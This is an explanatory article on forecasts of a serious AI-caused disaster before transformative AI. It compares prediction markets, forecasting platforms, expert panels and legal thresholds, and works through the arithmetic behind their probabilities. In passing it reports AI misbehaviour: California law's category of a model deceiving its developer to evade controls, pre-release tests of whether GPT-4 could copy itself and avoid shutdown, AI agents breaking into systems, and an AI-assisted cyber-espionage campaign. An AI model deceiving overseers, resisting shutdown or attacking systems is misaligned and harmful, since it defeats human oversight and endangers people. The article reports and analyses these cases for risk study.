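# Forecasts of a Serious AI Disaster Before Transformative AI

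## What is being forecast and how to read the numbers

A serious AI disaster is an event, caused mainly by artificial intelligence, that kills at least about 50 people or does at least about $1 billion of damage but falls short of a global catastrophe. Forecasting studies usually define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The range between those limits is enormous, and includes a hospital system error that kills sixty patients, a computer worm that does $20 billion of damage, and an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. Many researchers and forecasters expect some such event before AI becomes transformative, meaning able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. They often call it a warning shot, a term for any harmful AI event, short of a global catastrophe, that could alert people to a larger danger. The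 two terms overlap but are not equivalent, because a break-in by an AI system that kills nobody can still be a warning shot, and people may misread a disaster and take no warning from it.

### Why forecast disasters of this size

Public debate about AI risk mostly uses a different number, P(doom), which is a person's probability that AI will kill or ruin humanity. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

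Tim Harford discussed both remarks in the *Financial Times* that month, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts often predict too vaguely to be held to account. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then wait for the result. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast. Harford points out that people can observe smaller disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and that these may tell us something about the larger risks. Betting sites also have trouble with extinction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a survey of online forecasts, notes that nobody can collect on a winning bet that humanity will be wiped out, so traders have a reason to bet against it whatever they believe.

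Checking does happen with smaller events. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) concerned attacks in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, played some important part before 2025. The deadline passed, the answer was no, and the 132 people who had made forecasts got their scores. (Their final estimate of 0.4% deserves little credit, since by then there was hardly any time left for an attack.)

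Harford's other reason is that small losses inform us about large ones. This assumes that large disasters have the same causes as small ones, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

Critics of P(doom) do not necessarily reject more modest forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors republished in 2026, argues that estimates of extinction come from no validated model and may be only guesses. The authors limit this criticism to existential risk, and one of them advises a large panel that forecasts AI's effects. Forecasts of a serious AI disaster fall between extinction estimates and ordinary forecasts of AI's effects. They have deadlines and can draw on records of smaller AI harms and of accidents with other technologies, but there are too few past AI disasters to compute a rate.

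These forecasts could also mislead in a way that better data would not fix. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought hard about whether mainframes or laptops would meet it. Similarly, a correct probability of a billion-dollar loss could mislead if nobody asked what would cause the loss.

### Where the numbers come from

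A prediction market is a site where people bet on outcomes and observers read the price as a probability. Kalshi takes real money, while much of the betting on AI disasters happens on Manifold, where traders have mostly used play money. A forecasting platform combines people's probability estimates without betting. The best known is Metaculus, which explains in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market. Its users submit probabilities and earn scores designed to reward them for stating what they really believe. Metaculus then publishes a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Both kinds of site depend on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends in yes or no.

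Expert panels are slower, and their organisers choose the members. The largest on this subject is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Many questions about AI concern 2050, which is much further away than 300 days.

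AI models now forecast too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), that takes the median answer of four leading models. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger looked for the source of their disagreement. Individual researchers also publish estimates, usually with their reasoning.

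The remaining evidence comes from records of past harm and from insurers. Incident databases are public collections of reported harms involving AI systems; MIT runs a tracker that sorts such incidents by type and severity. The accident histories of earlier technologies offer a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens. Insurers have to price AI failures, and they worry most about accumulation risk, the risk that one cause triggers many claims at once.

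### The scale ladder

The forecast probability of a disaster depends heavily on how much harm counts as one. In one study, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave experts a severity scale with five levels. The lowest two involve no deaths, "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" means 100 to a million, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. The levels are broad enough that an accident that kills 150 people and an epidemic that kills 900,000 would both count as "severe."

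Forecasting questions instead set a threshold and count every event that reaches it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, uses the lowest common threshold for deaths, 50. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* and Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* both start at 100 deaths or $1 billion. Metaculus also has a stricter version of its question that starts at 1,000 deaths. The thresholds are listed below in order of deaths.

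| Deaths | Damage that counts instead | Where the rung appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | "Substantial" harm, MIT FutureTech |
| At least 50 | $100 billion | LEAP survey, Forecasting Research Institute |
| At least 100 | $1 billion | Metaculus; Manifold |
| At least 1,000 | $200 billion | Metaculus |
| At least 100,000 | $220 billion | AIRO dashboard, Forecasting Research Institute |
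| Over 1 million | $100 billion | "Catastrophic" harm, MIT FutureTech |
| Over 10% of people alive (about 800 million) | None | Global catastrophe, Forecasting Research Institute |

The death thresholds rise steadily down the table, but the dollar thresholds do not. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives $10 million of damage per death for the questions that start at 100 deaths, about $2 million for AIRO, and $2 billion for the LEAP survey. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would therefore settle the lower Metaculus question and the Manifold market, if it met their other conditions, but would leave the LEAP question open. This makes LEAP's figure mostly a forecast of deaths, while the $1 billion questions are to a much greater extent forecasts of expensive failures.

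When two questions differ only in their minimum severity, the gap between their forecasts is the probability that the worst event falls between the two thresholds. In October 2025, Metaculus showed an 80% chance of an AI disaster causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance of one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Every event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so the implied chance that the worst event falls between them is 40%. That estimate is only as reliable as the two forecasts, and 141 people had answered one question and 41 the other. In thinly traded markets, the figures can contradict each other. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reported Manifold probabilities of 55% for an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for one with at least 10,000, although the deadlier disaster cannot be the more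 likely of the two.

### Medians, conditions and yearly rates

Most published forecasts are medians, meaning half the answers were higher and half were lower. A median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but it doesn't show how far apart the answers were. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, asked its members how likely AI was to kill more than a million people in any one year of the following decade. Six of them answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined these with a geometric mean, which gives low answers more weight than an ordinary average does, and published 9.7%. The median is 13% and the ordinary average is about 17%. All three are valid summaries, but none shows that the highest answer was forty times the lowest. One member admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

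A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters then estimated when the event would happen if it happened at all, giving a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Combined with the median expert's 62%, this implies a 31% chance of the event by 2035, rather than 50%.

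Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal claims. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats this as a known flaw of the method. In the LEAP survey, experts gave a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 a probability of 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Speed may account for the whole gap, but a world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways too, such as its politics or levels of investment, and the 5% includes the effects of those differences. Some forecasts also depend on unstated conditions. A number of LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, so their probabilities for the largest disasters already depend on a guess about how people would respond to a smaller one.

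Probabilities over different periods become comparable once they are yearly rates. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose this rate, *h*, stays the same every year. The chance of getting through *n* years without a disaster is then (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For the experts' 62%, with about 24.5 years between the survey and the end of 2050:

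(1 − *h*)^24.5 = 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so *h* = 1 − 0.38^(1/24.5) ≈ 0.039

A 62% chance over 24.5 years is equivalent to a constant risk of 3.9% a year. The superforecasters' 70% is equivalent to 4.8% a year and the public's 35% to 1.7%. Dividing 62 by 24.5 gives 2.5%, which is too low because each year's risk applies only to the shrinking share of cases in which nothing has happened yet.

The annual rate assumes that the risk is the same every year, and the panel's own timing allows a rough check of this. A constant 3.9% a year gives a 31% chance by the end of 2035, which matches the figure above if the experts' condition means "if it happens by 2050". That is a little surprising, since the same experts expect AI to become much more capable over those decades. Disagreement among the experts may explain some of it. If some think the risk is high and others think it is low, each year without a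 disaster makes the low estimates more likely to be right, which holds the combined rate down even if every expert thinks the danger is growing.

When a market covers several deadlines, its prices show the yearly rates without any such assumption. In October 2025, the Manifold market stood at 25% for an incident by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027. The extra 20 points come from the 75% of cases with no incident by the end of 2026, so the rate for 2027 is 20/75, or about 27%. This is seven times the LEAP experts' rate. Manifold's lower damage threshold probably explains much of the gap, though its traders may also be more worried than the experts.

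### The missing "before"

Nearly all of these questions ask by which year a disaster will happen, and almost none ask whether it will happen before transformative AI. The few that mention advanced AI tend to cover the years after it arrives. For instance, one Metaculus question is about an engineered pandemic within five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Estimating the chance of a disaster before transformative AI therefore requires combining a forecast of the disaster with a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

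The second forecast is hard to define precisely. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that brought the term "transformative AI" into wide use, defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and it means the comparison literally. The industrial revolution changed the six measures of human welfare and power that the foundation charted more than the Black Death or either world war did. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* notes that people define transformative AI by its effects on the world, whereas they define AGI by what a system can do. Open Philanthropy allows that AI might make such a transition all but inevitable well before most of the change arrives, as may have been true of the industrial revolution by 1810. It would be very hard to write resolution criteria for that point, so question writers have a good reason to use AGI instead.

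Definitions of AGI also differ. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does arrive, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Forecasters on Metaculus, who use a different definition, expect their "first general AI system" in the early 2030s. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours finds the Metaculus definition both too strict, because it includes robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry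 out long projects. It also suspects that the site attracts people with an unusual interest in AI.

Those two dates are almost twenty years apart, so the chance of a disaster by each is very different. If the annual chance of a disaster on LEAP's definition stayed at 3.9%, the total chance would be about 23% by the end of 2032 and 62% by the end of 2050.

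## How forecasting questions define an AI-caused disaster

A yearly rate such as the LEAP experts' 3.9% covers only the events that their question counts, and other question writers count different events. Metaculus has two questions about AI malfunction before 2032. Manifold has Oleg Eterevsky's market on $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths, a series on death tolls by the user Scrooge McDuck, a copy of a question by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and several markets on "rogue" AI. A disaster large enough to meet the size threshold of every question could still resolve only one of them.

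In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck complained that markets on human extinction trade like opinion polls, and he designed his own markets to fix this. Deaths from plagues and wars follow a power law, in which a few events cause most of the deaths, and he expected AI deaths to follow a similar curve. His markets ask about the same kind of event at different death tolls, so that the prices trace the curve. The edition that runs to 2040 has eight markets, with thresholds rising tenfold from 100 deaths to a billion. An earlier edition covers the years before 2029.

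In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini objected to vague claims about AI that nobody can refute. He asked readers about 30 questions, and for half of them he wanted a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Asking for a range avoids choosing a threshold, but Carlini reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that readers gave ranges far too narrow for the confidence they claimed.

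### Deaths, dollars and the rate between them

Eterevsky's Manifold market and the lower Metaculus question both equate a death with $10 million of damage, but only Eterevsky's market adds the two together. An accident that killed 60 people and destroyed $500 million of property would fall short of both Metaculus thresholds. It would count in Eterevsky's market, because the deaths would add $600 million to the damage, for a total of $1.1 billion.

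Other writers equated a death with very different amounts of damage. Carlini's question, copied on Manifold as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, concerns "X thousand deaths, or X billion dollars in damage", which is $1 million per death. An airliner crash that kills 200 people equals $2 billion of damage on Eterevsky's scale and $200 million on Carlini's. The rate is $200 million per death in the larger Metaculus question and $100,000 at the "catastrophic" level in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

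Question writers also disagree about what counts as damage. Eterevsky generally excludes stock market swings, such as a fall in a company's shares after its chatbot says something embarrassing, or a crash that soon reverses. But Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which covers $100 million of damage in 2026, includes "economic harm from market disruptions". Scrooge McDuck's series and the rogue-AI markets don't count financial losses, so a cyberattack cannot resolve them unless people die.

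### What counts as AI, and as its cause

Eterevsky requires a "sufficiently advanced AI model" and rules out ordinary software bugs and narrow machine learning, such as speech recognition. Scrooge McDuck accepts any system that "relied on artificial intelligence for its decisions", which could include a fairly simple medical classifier. Carlini uses "AI system" for a system that acts without human input, but does not define the term further.

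The causal tests matter more, because almost any large accident has several causes. Eterevsky requires that the harm follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and that it would not have happened without the AI. Scrooge McDuck requires the AI to be the main cause and to have done something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. Carlini asks who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that no human reviews, a collapse counts. If an engineer who knows that the AI makes mistakes reviews the design and signs it off, the collapse is the engineer's fault and doesn't count, even if the AI made the error.

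Carlini's rule could exclude many disasters, because companies often have a person approve work so that somebody is accountable. Under the rule, that approval shifts the blame from the AI to the person, however carelessly they read the design. Eterevsky lists the collapse of an AI-designed building among the events that would qualify and doesn't mention review, but his comments on computer code suggest that he too would hesitate to count the collapse if a human had reviewed the design thoroughly.

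The weakest tests of AI's role require only that people attribute an event to AI or that AI be involved in it. In the Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. It resolved no, but it would also have resolved no if such an attack had succeeded and its use of AI had stayed secret. Metaculus' question about cyberattacks before 2025 was looser, since it required only that an attack use a language model "in some important way".

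### Misuse and negligence

Whether a question counts misuse matters a good deal, because many feared disasters involve a person who wants to cause harm. The Metaculus malfunction questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, so they exclude disasters that a human ordered.

Eterevsky would count a disaster as AI-caused if a human told an AI to cause it and left the details to the AI, but not if the AI only helped with research. Similarly, if terrorists built a bomb with ChatGPT's help, he would count it if ChatGPT had invented a much more powerful new type of bomb, but not if it was an ordinary bomb that they could have built from a manual.

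Scrooge McDuck excludes an AI that correctly follows orders from a person with the authority to give them. The exclusion covers an army's weapons but probably not a criminal's. He hasn't settled how to treat engineered disease. In the comments on Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, a trader asked about a laboratory that uses AI to design a pathogen that causes a pandemic and kills more than 10 million people. He replied that it would depend on whether the staff had made an obvious blunder, on the laboratory's safety record, and on how far the AI's work explained the pathogen's spread and deadliness. This is a serious gap in a series of markets with thresholds of up to a billion deaths. Scrooge McDuck considers synthetic plagues a massive risk and called it shameful to leave such an ambiguity in his markets.

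Forecasting questions also differ on when to count military uses of AI. Eterevsky counts a strike by AI-led military hardware only if its operators did not intend it and a manually directed strike would have gone differently. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* includes misuse and lists weapons among the systems it covers. One trader bought "yes" shares after linking to an article about AI weapons in Ukraine.

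The questions also differ on whether disasters involving human negligence count. When a trader asked Eterevsky about an AI that went wrong while the people who had agreed to check it regularly failed to do so, he called that "a clear YES". The Metaculus malfunction questions exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor an AI properly. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which concerns a million deaths, requires behaviour that the operators could not reasonably have predicted and excludes cases in which they knew the risk and ignored it.

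If the negligence exclusions were read strictly, few disasters would count, because investigators of large accidents usually find that somebody skipped a check or ignored a warning. The disasters that did count would be ones that careful people failed to foresee, and careless deployment seems at least as likely to cause 100 deaths.

### How long one disaster may last

Most questions concern a single event, but their writers use different rules for what counts as one. Carlini combines deaths from separate failures if they occur within three days, so he would add together all deaths that self-driving cars cause through their own fault in that time. Scrooge McDuck sets no time limit if the deaths come from the same AI problem, such as one glitch that kills people over several months. The rogue-AI markets combine deaths from different AI systems if they happen within 365 days.

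The market on 1,000 deaths by 2035 originally called for "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents". A trader then asked whether a large fleet of self-driving cars would count if it was safer than human drivers but still killed 1,000 people over the years. The creator said it would, so the market could resolve yes because of a technology that saved lives overall.

### Who decides

Eterevsky judges his own market and has promised not to bet on it. If a year brings only borderline events, he plans to resolve that year as N/A, which cancels the trades. This rule can push the price above the chance traders assign to an unambiguous AI disaster. Suppose they see a 30% chance of a clear yes, a 20% chance of a borderline case and a 50% chance of a clear no. Because trades are cancelled in the borderline case, the price should settle at 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. Eterevsky has also considered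 resolving borderline years at 50%, which would give a price of 40% for the same beliefs.

Other question writers let someone else decide whether an event counts. The market on 1,000 deaths requires an official report or an article from a major news organisation that names AI as a primary cause. Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur* resolves to whatever Rob Toews, the *Forbes* columnist who made the prediction, decides in his own review, even if the market's creator disagrees. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* depends on 100 "agentic" deaths from AI and leaves the method of counting them "TBD". One trader asked whether errors by medical assistants would count.

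### The same disasters under each set of rules

Five cases, some real and some altered, bring out these differences.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, disrupted airlines and hospitals, and cost billions of dollars. Nobody has shown that an AI wrote the faulty code, but a trader asked Eterevsky what would follow if one had. He replied that he would hesitate to blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, since many people use autocomplete but "nobody blames AI for the bugs in their code". His answer will become harder to defend as programmers review less of the code AI writes.

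Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor reading. That software followed fixed rules, so almost any definition of an AI-caused disaster would exclude the real crashes. The table uses a hypothetical version in which a modern AI model controlled the nose.

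The third case is the combined total of suicides over several years among users of different chatbots. In the fourth, a criminal orders a cyberattack that AI agents plan and run, causing more than $1 billion of damage but no deaths. The fifth is the January 2025 fall in technology shares, which erased around $1 trillion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

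| Case | Metaculus, malfunction | Manifold, Eterevsky | Scrooge McDuck, death tolls | Carlini | Manifold, rogue AI (ignoring its million-death minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, with AI-written code | Doubtful: poor testing may be negligence | Probably not if a human reviewed the code | No, unless people died | Not if a human signed off the code | No, unless people died |
| 737 MAX crashes, with an AI model in control | Doubtful: negligence | Yes, each crash alone | Yes, as one disaster with 346 deaths | Not if engineers signed off the design | Not if the maker ignored a known risk |
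| Chatbot-linked suicides | Probably not: no single event | Only if one chatbot persuaded 100 people | Only those with the same AI fault | Only those within three days | Perhaps, for deaths within a year |
| Cyberattack run by AI agents | No: human orders | Yes, if it needed AI | No: nobody died | Probably not: the criminal is at fault | No: human decision |
| Fall in shares after DeepSeek's release | No: nothing malfunctioned | No: market swing | No: nobody died | No: no AI at fault | No: nobody died |

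Several of these verdicts are judgement calls, and a question's creator could decide otherwise. Eterevsky's rules are hard to reconcile on the suicides. He lists a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves as a qualifying example, but he excludes cumulative damage from multiple incidents, and the 100 people would probably not all die at the same time.

### Legal thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, sets a similar boundary. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model, one of the most advanced general-purpose systems, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft, which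 the Assembly also analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

The final figures resemble those in the forecasting questions, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths and requires only a contributing cause, not the main one. It also covers only certain conduct. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* mentions expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and autonomous cyberattacks. The attack by AI agents in the table could therefore qualify if it did enough property damage and nobody supervised the agents. The chatbot suicides would not qualify because they were not a single incident, and the fall in shares after DeepSeek's release would not count because the law disregards lost equity value.

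The same law uses a much lower bar for a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Labor Code also counts theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if the theft leads to property damage, but Mayer Brown's summary of the reporting duty mentions only death or bodily injury.

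The European Union's AI Act sets an even lower threshold. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A single chatbot-linked suicide could therefore qualify, whereas Californian law requires more than 50 casualties at once for a catastrophe. The European definition serves a different purpose, which is to determine when a company must file a report. A forecasting question with so low a threshold would have resolved long ago.

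Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether rules of this kind catch the incidents they are meant to. They built a sequence of eight criteria, including whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders, and applied it to ten documented incidents. They classified five as "escalate", meaning they needed an international response, two as "alert" and three as "discard". A cyber-espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code went straight to "escalate". They classified an alleged plot to use the poison ricin as "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

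Their criteria differ from the forecasting questions in two ways. They leave out human intent, partly because officials can rarely establish it in the first assessment of an incident. They also group small harms that share a root cause. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. The researchers rated each image as a minor or moderate harm, and the episode reached "escalate" only after they assessed the images together. They criticise California's law for having no provision for grouping harms in this way.

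The paper's evidence for its own solution is uneven. The researchers classed both the Grok episode and a second case, psychological harm to chatbot users, as "escalate", but neither reached the required fourth level of severity in any one category on their numerical scales, so the verdicts rested partly on judgement. The test was also small, covering ten incidents that the people who designed the criteria chose and assessed.

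### How far wording can move a probability

A forecaster can give very different answers to these questions without changing her beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI will play a decisive part in a billion-dollar disaster. She expects half of such disasters to be deliberate attacks, 30% to be accidents in which people neglected a known risk, and 20% to be malfunctions that surprised careful operators. Over five years, her answer to a question that counts all three should be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If the question excludes attacks, the annual chance falls to about 5% and her answer to 23%. If it also excludes negligence, the annual chance is about 2% and her answer is 10%.

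Market prices show similar gaps. On the rogue-AI market, traders put the chance of a million deaths by 2030 at 3%. In early 2025, traders on another market on the same site, which also counted misuse, put the chance of a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030 at 32%. For a million deaths by 2040, the rogue-AI market implied 15%, and Manifold's price in Scrooge McDuck's series was 25%. Wording probably explains part of each gap, but the rogue-AI market had only eight traders and the prices come from different dates, so the gaps are a poor measure of how much wording matters.

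The Metaculus malfunction question has much stricter rules than Eterevsky's market, since it excludes disasters caused by human orders or negligence. Yet its forecasters gave 80% for an event before 2032, while Eterevsky's traders at one point gave 71% by the end of 2030. The extra year accounts for some of the difference, and the two groups may disagree about the danger. Many Metaculus forecasters may also have answered the headline without applying the exclusions, in which case their 80% is closer to a forecast of any billion-dollar AI disaster than of the narrow kind that would settle the question.

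## Forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Metaculus has a question on whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. It has attracted about twice as many people as Oleg Eterevsky's similar market on Manifold. The median forecast rose from 75% in January 2025, with 135 forecasters, to 80% in October 2025, with 141, when the question was still open. The median for a companion question, which has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, rose faster, from 25% in December 2024, with 36 forecasters, to 40% in October 2025, with 41.

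Even an unchanged forecast would have implied a higher yearly risk, because the deadline was getting closer. A 75% chance with seven years left is equivalent to a constant risk of about 18% a year, and an 80% chance with a little over six years left is equivalent to about 23% a year. On the companion question, the implied yearly risk rose from about 4% to about 8%. The 23% rate is six times the LEAP experts' rate, though their question has a much higher damage threshold.

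Very few people produced these changes. Only five forecasters joined the companion question in those ten months, and because the median gives more weight to recent answers, a few new or revised forecasts could have moved it by 15 points.

Forecasters also disagreed in ways the medians don't show. In January 2025 the mean answer to the first question was 64%, well below the median, because some forecasters gave very low probabilities. On the companion question the mean was 30.5%, above the median, because some gave very high ones. The chance that the worst malfunction falls between the two thresholds is 50% based on the medians but 34% based on the means.

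If malfunctions happen independently and at a steady rate, the October 2025 figures imply that nearly a third of those that reach the lower threshold would also reach 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, which is oddly high. An 80% chance of at least one malfunction at the lower threshold corresponds to an average of 1.6 before 2032, since e^−1.6 ≈ 0.2 is the chance of none. A 40% chance of at least one at the higher threshold corresponds to an average of 0.5. Forecasters may expect AI failures to be that extreme, but the 41 people who answered the question about the higher threshold may also be more worried than the 141 who answered the one about the lower threshold.

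Metaculus has a longer record on worse events. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one happens this century, will result from an AI failure. In October 2024 the median of 384 forecasters was 30%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 67%. The median rose to 40% in early 2025 and fell to 25%, from 468 forecasters, by June 2026. A follow-up question is whether such an AI catastrophe would wipe out at least 95% of humanity. Its median fell from 65% in October 2024 to 30%, from 329 forecasters, by June 2026. The fall on the first question doesn't show that forecasters came to think AI was safer, because AI's share of the danger also shrinks if they become more worried about war or disease.

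### Manifold's small markets

Eterevsky's Manifold market had 70 traders in July 2025 and 71 in October. The table gives its price for each of six deadlines and the yearly risks those prices imply.

| Deadline (end of year) | Price, July 2025 | Risk in that year | Price, October 2025 | Risk in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | | 8% | |
| 2026 | 34% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 17% | 45% | 27% |
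| 2028 | 53% | 15% | 54% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 4% | 62% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% | 71% | 24% |

In July the prices implied a 4% risk in 2029 and a 36% risk in 2030. There is no obvious reason for such a jump, and the people who bet on 2030 probably hadn't compared its price with the one for 2029. By October somebody had pushed the 2029 price up, and the yearly risks looked more sensible. This didn't take much betting. Between July and October, total trading over the market's lifetime rose from 3,945 to 5,068 units of Manifold's play money, and the price for a disaster by the end of 2026 fell from 34% to 25%.

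Many other markets are far smaller. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* had six traders in March 2025 and stood at 21% for an accident that kills at least 500 people before 2028. The market on 1,000 deaths blamed on AI by the end of 2035 stood at 70% on Manifold in December 2025, with three traders, and at 73% in February 2026, with six. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?*, which a single death could settle, stood at 11% in March 2026, with five traders.

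Summaries of such small markets can be badly misleading. In December 2025 only three people had traded the Manifold copy of Nicholas Carlini's question about the worst AI failure by 2027. They put 64% on the lowest range, below 100 deaths or $100 million in damage, and 15% on outcomes of at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. The page displayed an "expected" toll of 142,000 deaths, or $142 billion. Nearly all of that figure comes from a 5% price on the top range, which starts at 100,000 deaths and has no upper limit. The five lower ranges add fewer than 6,000 deaths, even if each is counted at its maximum.

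### Leo Gao's market on a warning shot

Leo Gao, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, created the Manifold market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* It resolves yes if one event makes several major AI developers sharply change direction at the same time and work much harder on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The price was 16% with 67 traders in April 2025 and 18% with 69 traders in December 2025. Because the deadline was much closer by December, the implied yearly risk had risen from about 11% to about 20%. The rise may reflect a lack of attention to the market more than growing concern, since only two traders had joined in eight months.

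Under Gao's rules, an AI disaster that killed 5,000 people would not count as a warning shot if the companies carried on as before, though a laboratory demonstration that hurt nobody could. The essayist Gwern calls the usual meaning of "warning shot" circular, because people apply the term only to events that have already convinced them of a risk. Gao partly avoids this circularity by looking at what companies do, but one of his tests still depends on whether people broadly accept the event as a warning shot.

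It is unclear how Gao resolved the market. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, but his rules made it difficult for the market to resolve yes. They exclude a series of smaller events that change attitudes gradually. They also require a change of course by at least two organisations from a list of six: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Anthropic isn't on the list, so such a change by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would not be enough. Google owns DeepMind, so a literal reading would let one company count as two, but another passage requires "more than 2" labs.

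An earlier dispute gives some idea of how strictly traders read the rules. One trader suggested that OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4, during which outside testers checked whether the model could copy itself and avoid being shut down, might count as a change of behaviour. A user who held "no" shares replied that the wait continued a gradual trend and that no other lab had suddenly changed course.

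### Why there is little real money on AI disasters

Prediction markets handled over $20 billion of bets in January 2026, up from $1.2 billion a month about a year earlier, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket, the two largest sites, appears to have offered a market on a serious AI disaster.

Part of the reason is that bets involving death cause trouble for these companies. The New Republic's *Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul* reports that Kalshi told the magazine it doesn't allow markets directly tied to death. Kalshi had taken $54 million in bets on when Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. When air strikes killed him in February 2026, it issued refunds, which infuriated traders who had predicted his removal. Polymarket is more permissive and took over $529 million in bets on American strikes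 against Iran. But within hours it removed a market on the detonation of a nuclear weapon, after nearly $1 million of trading, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

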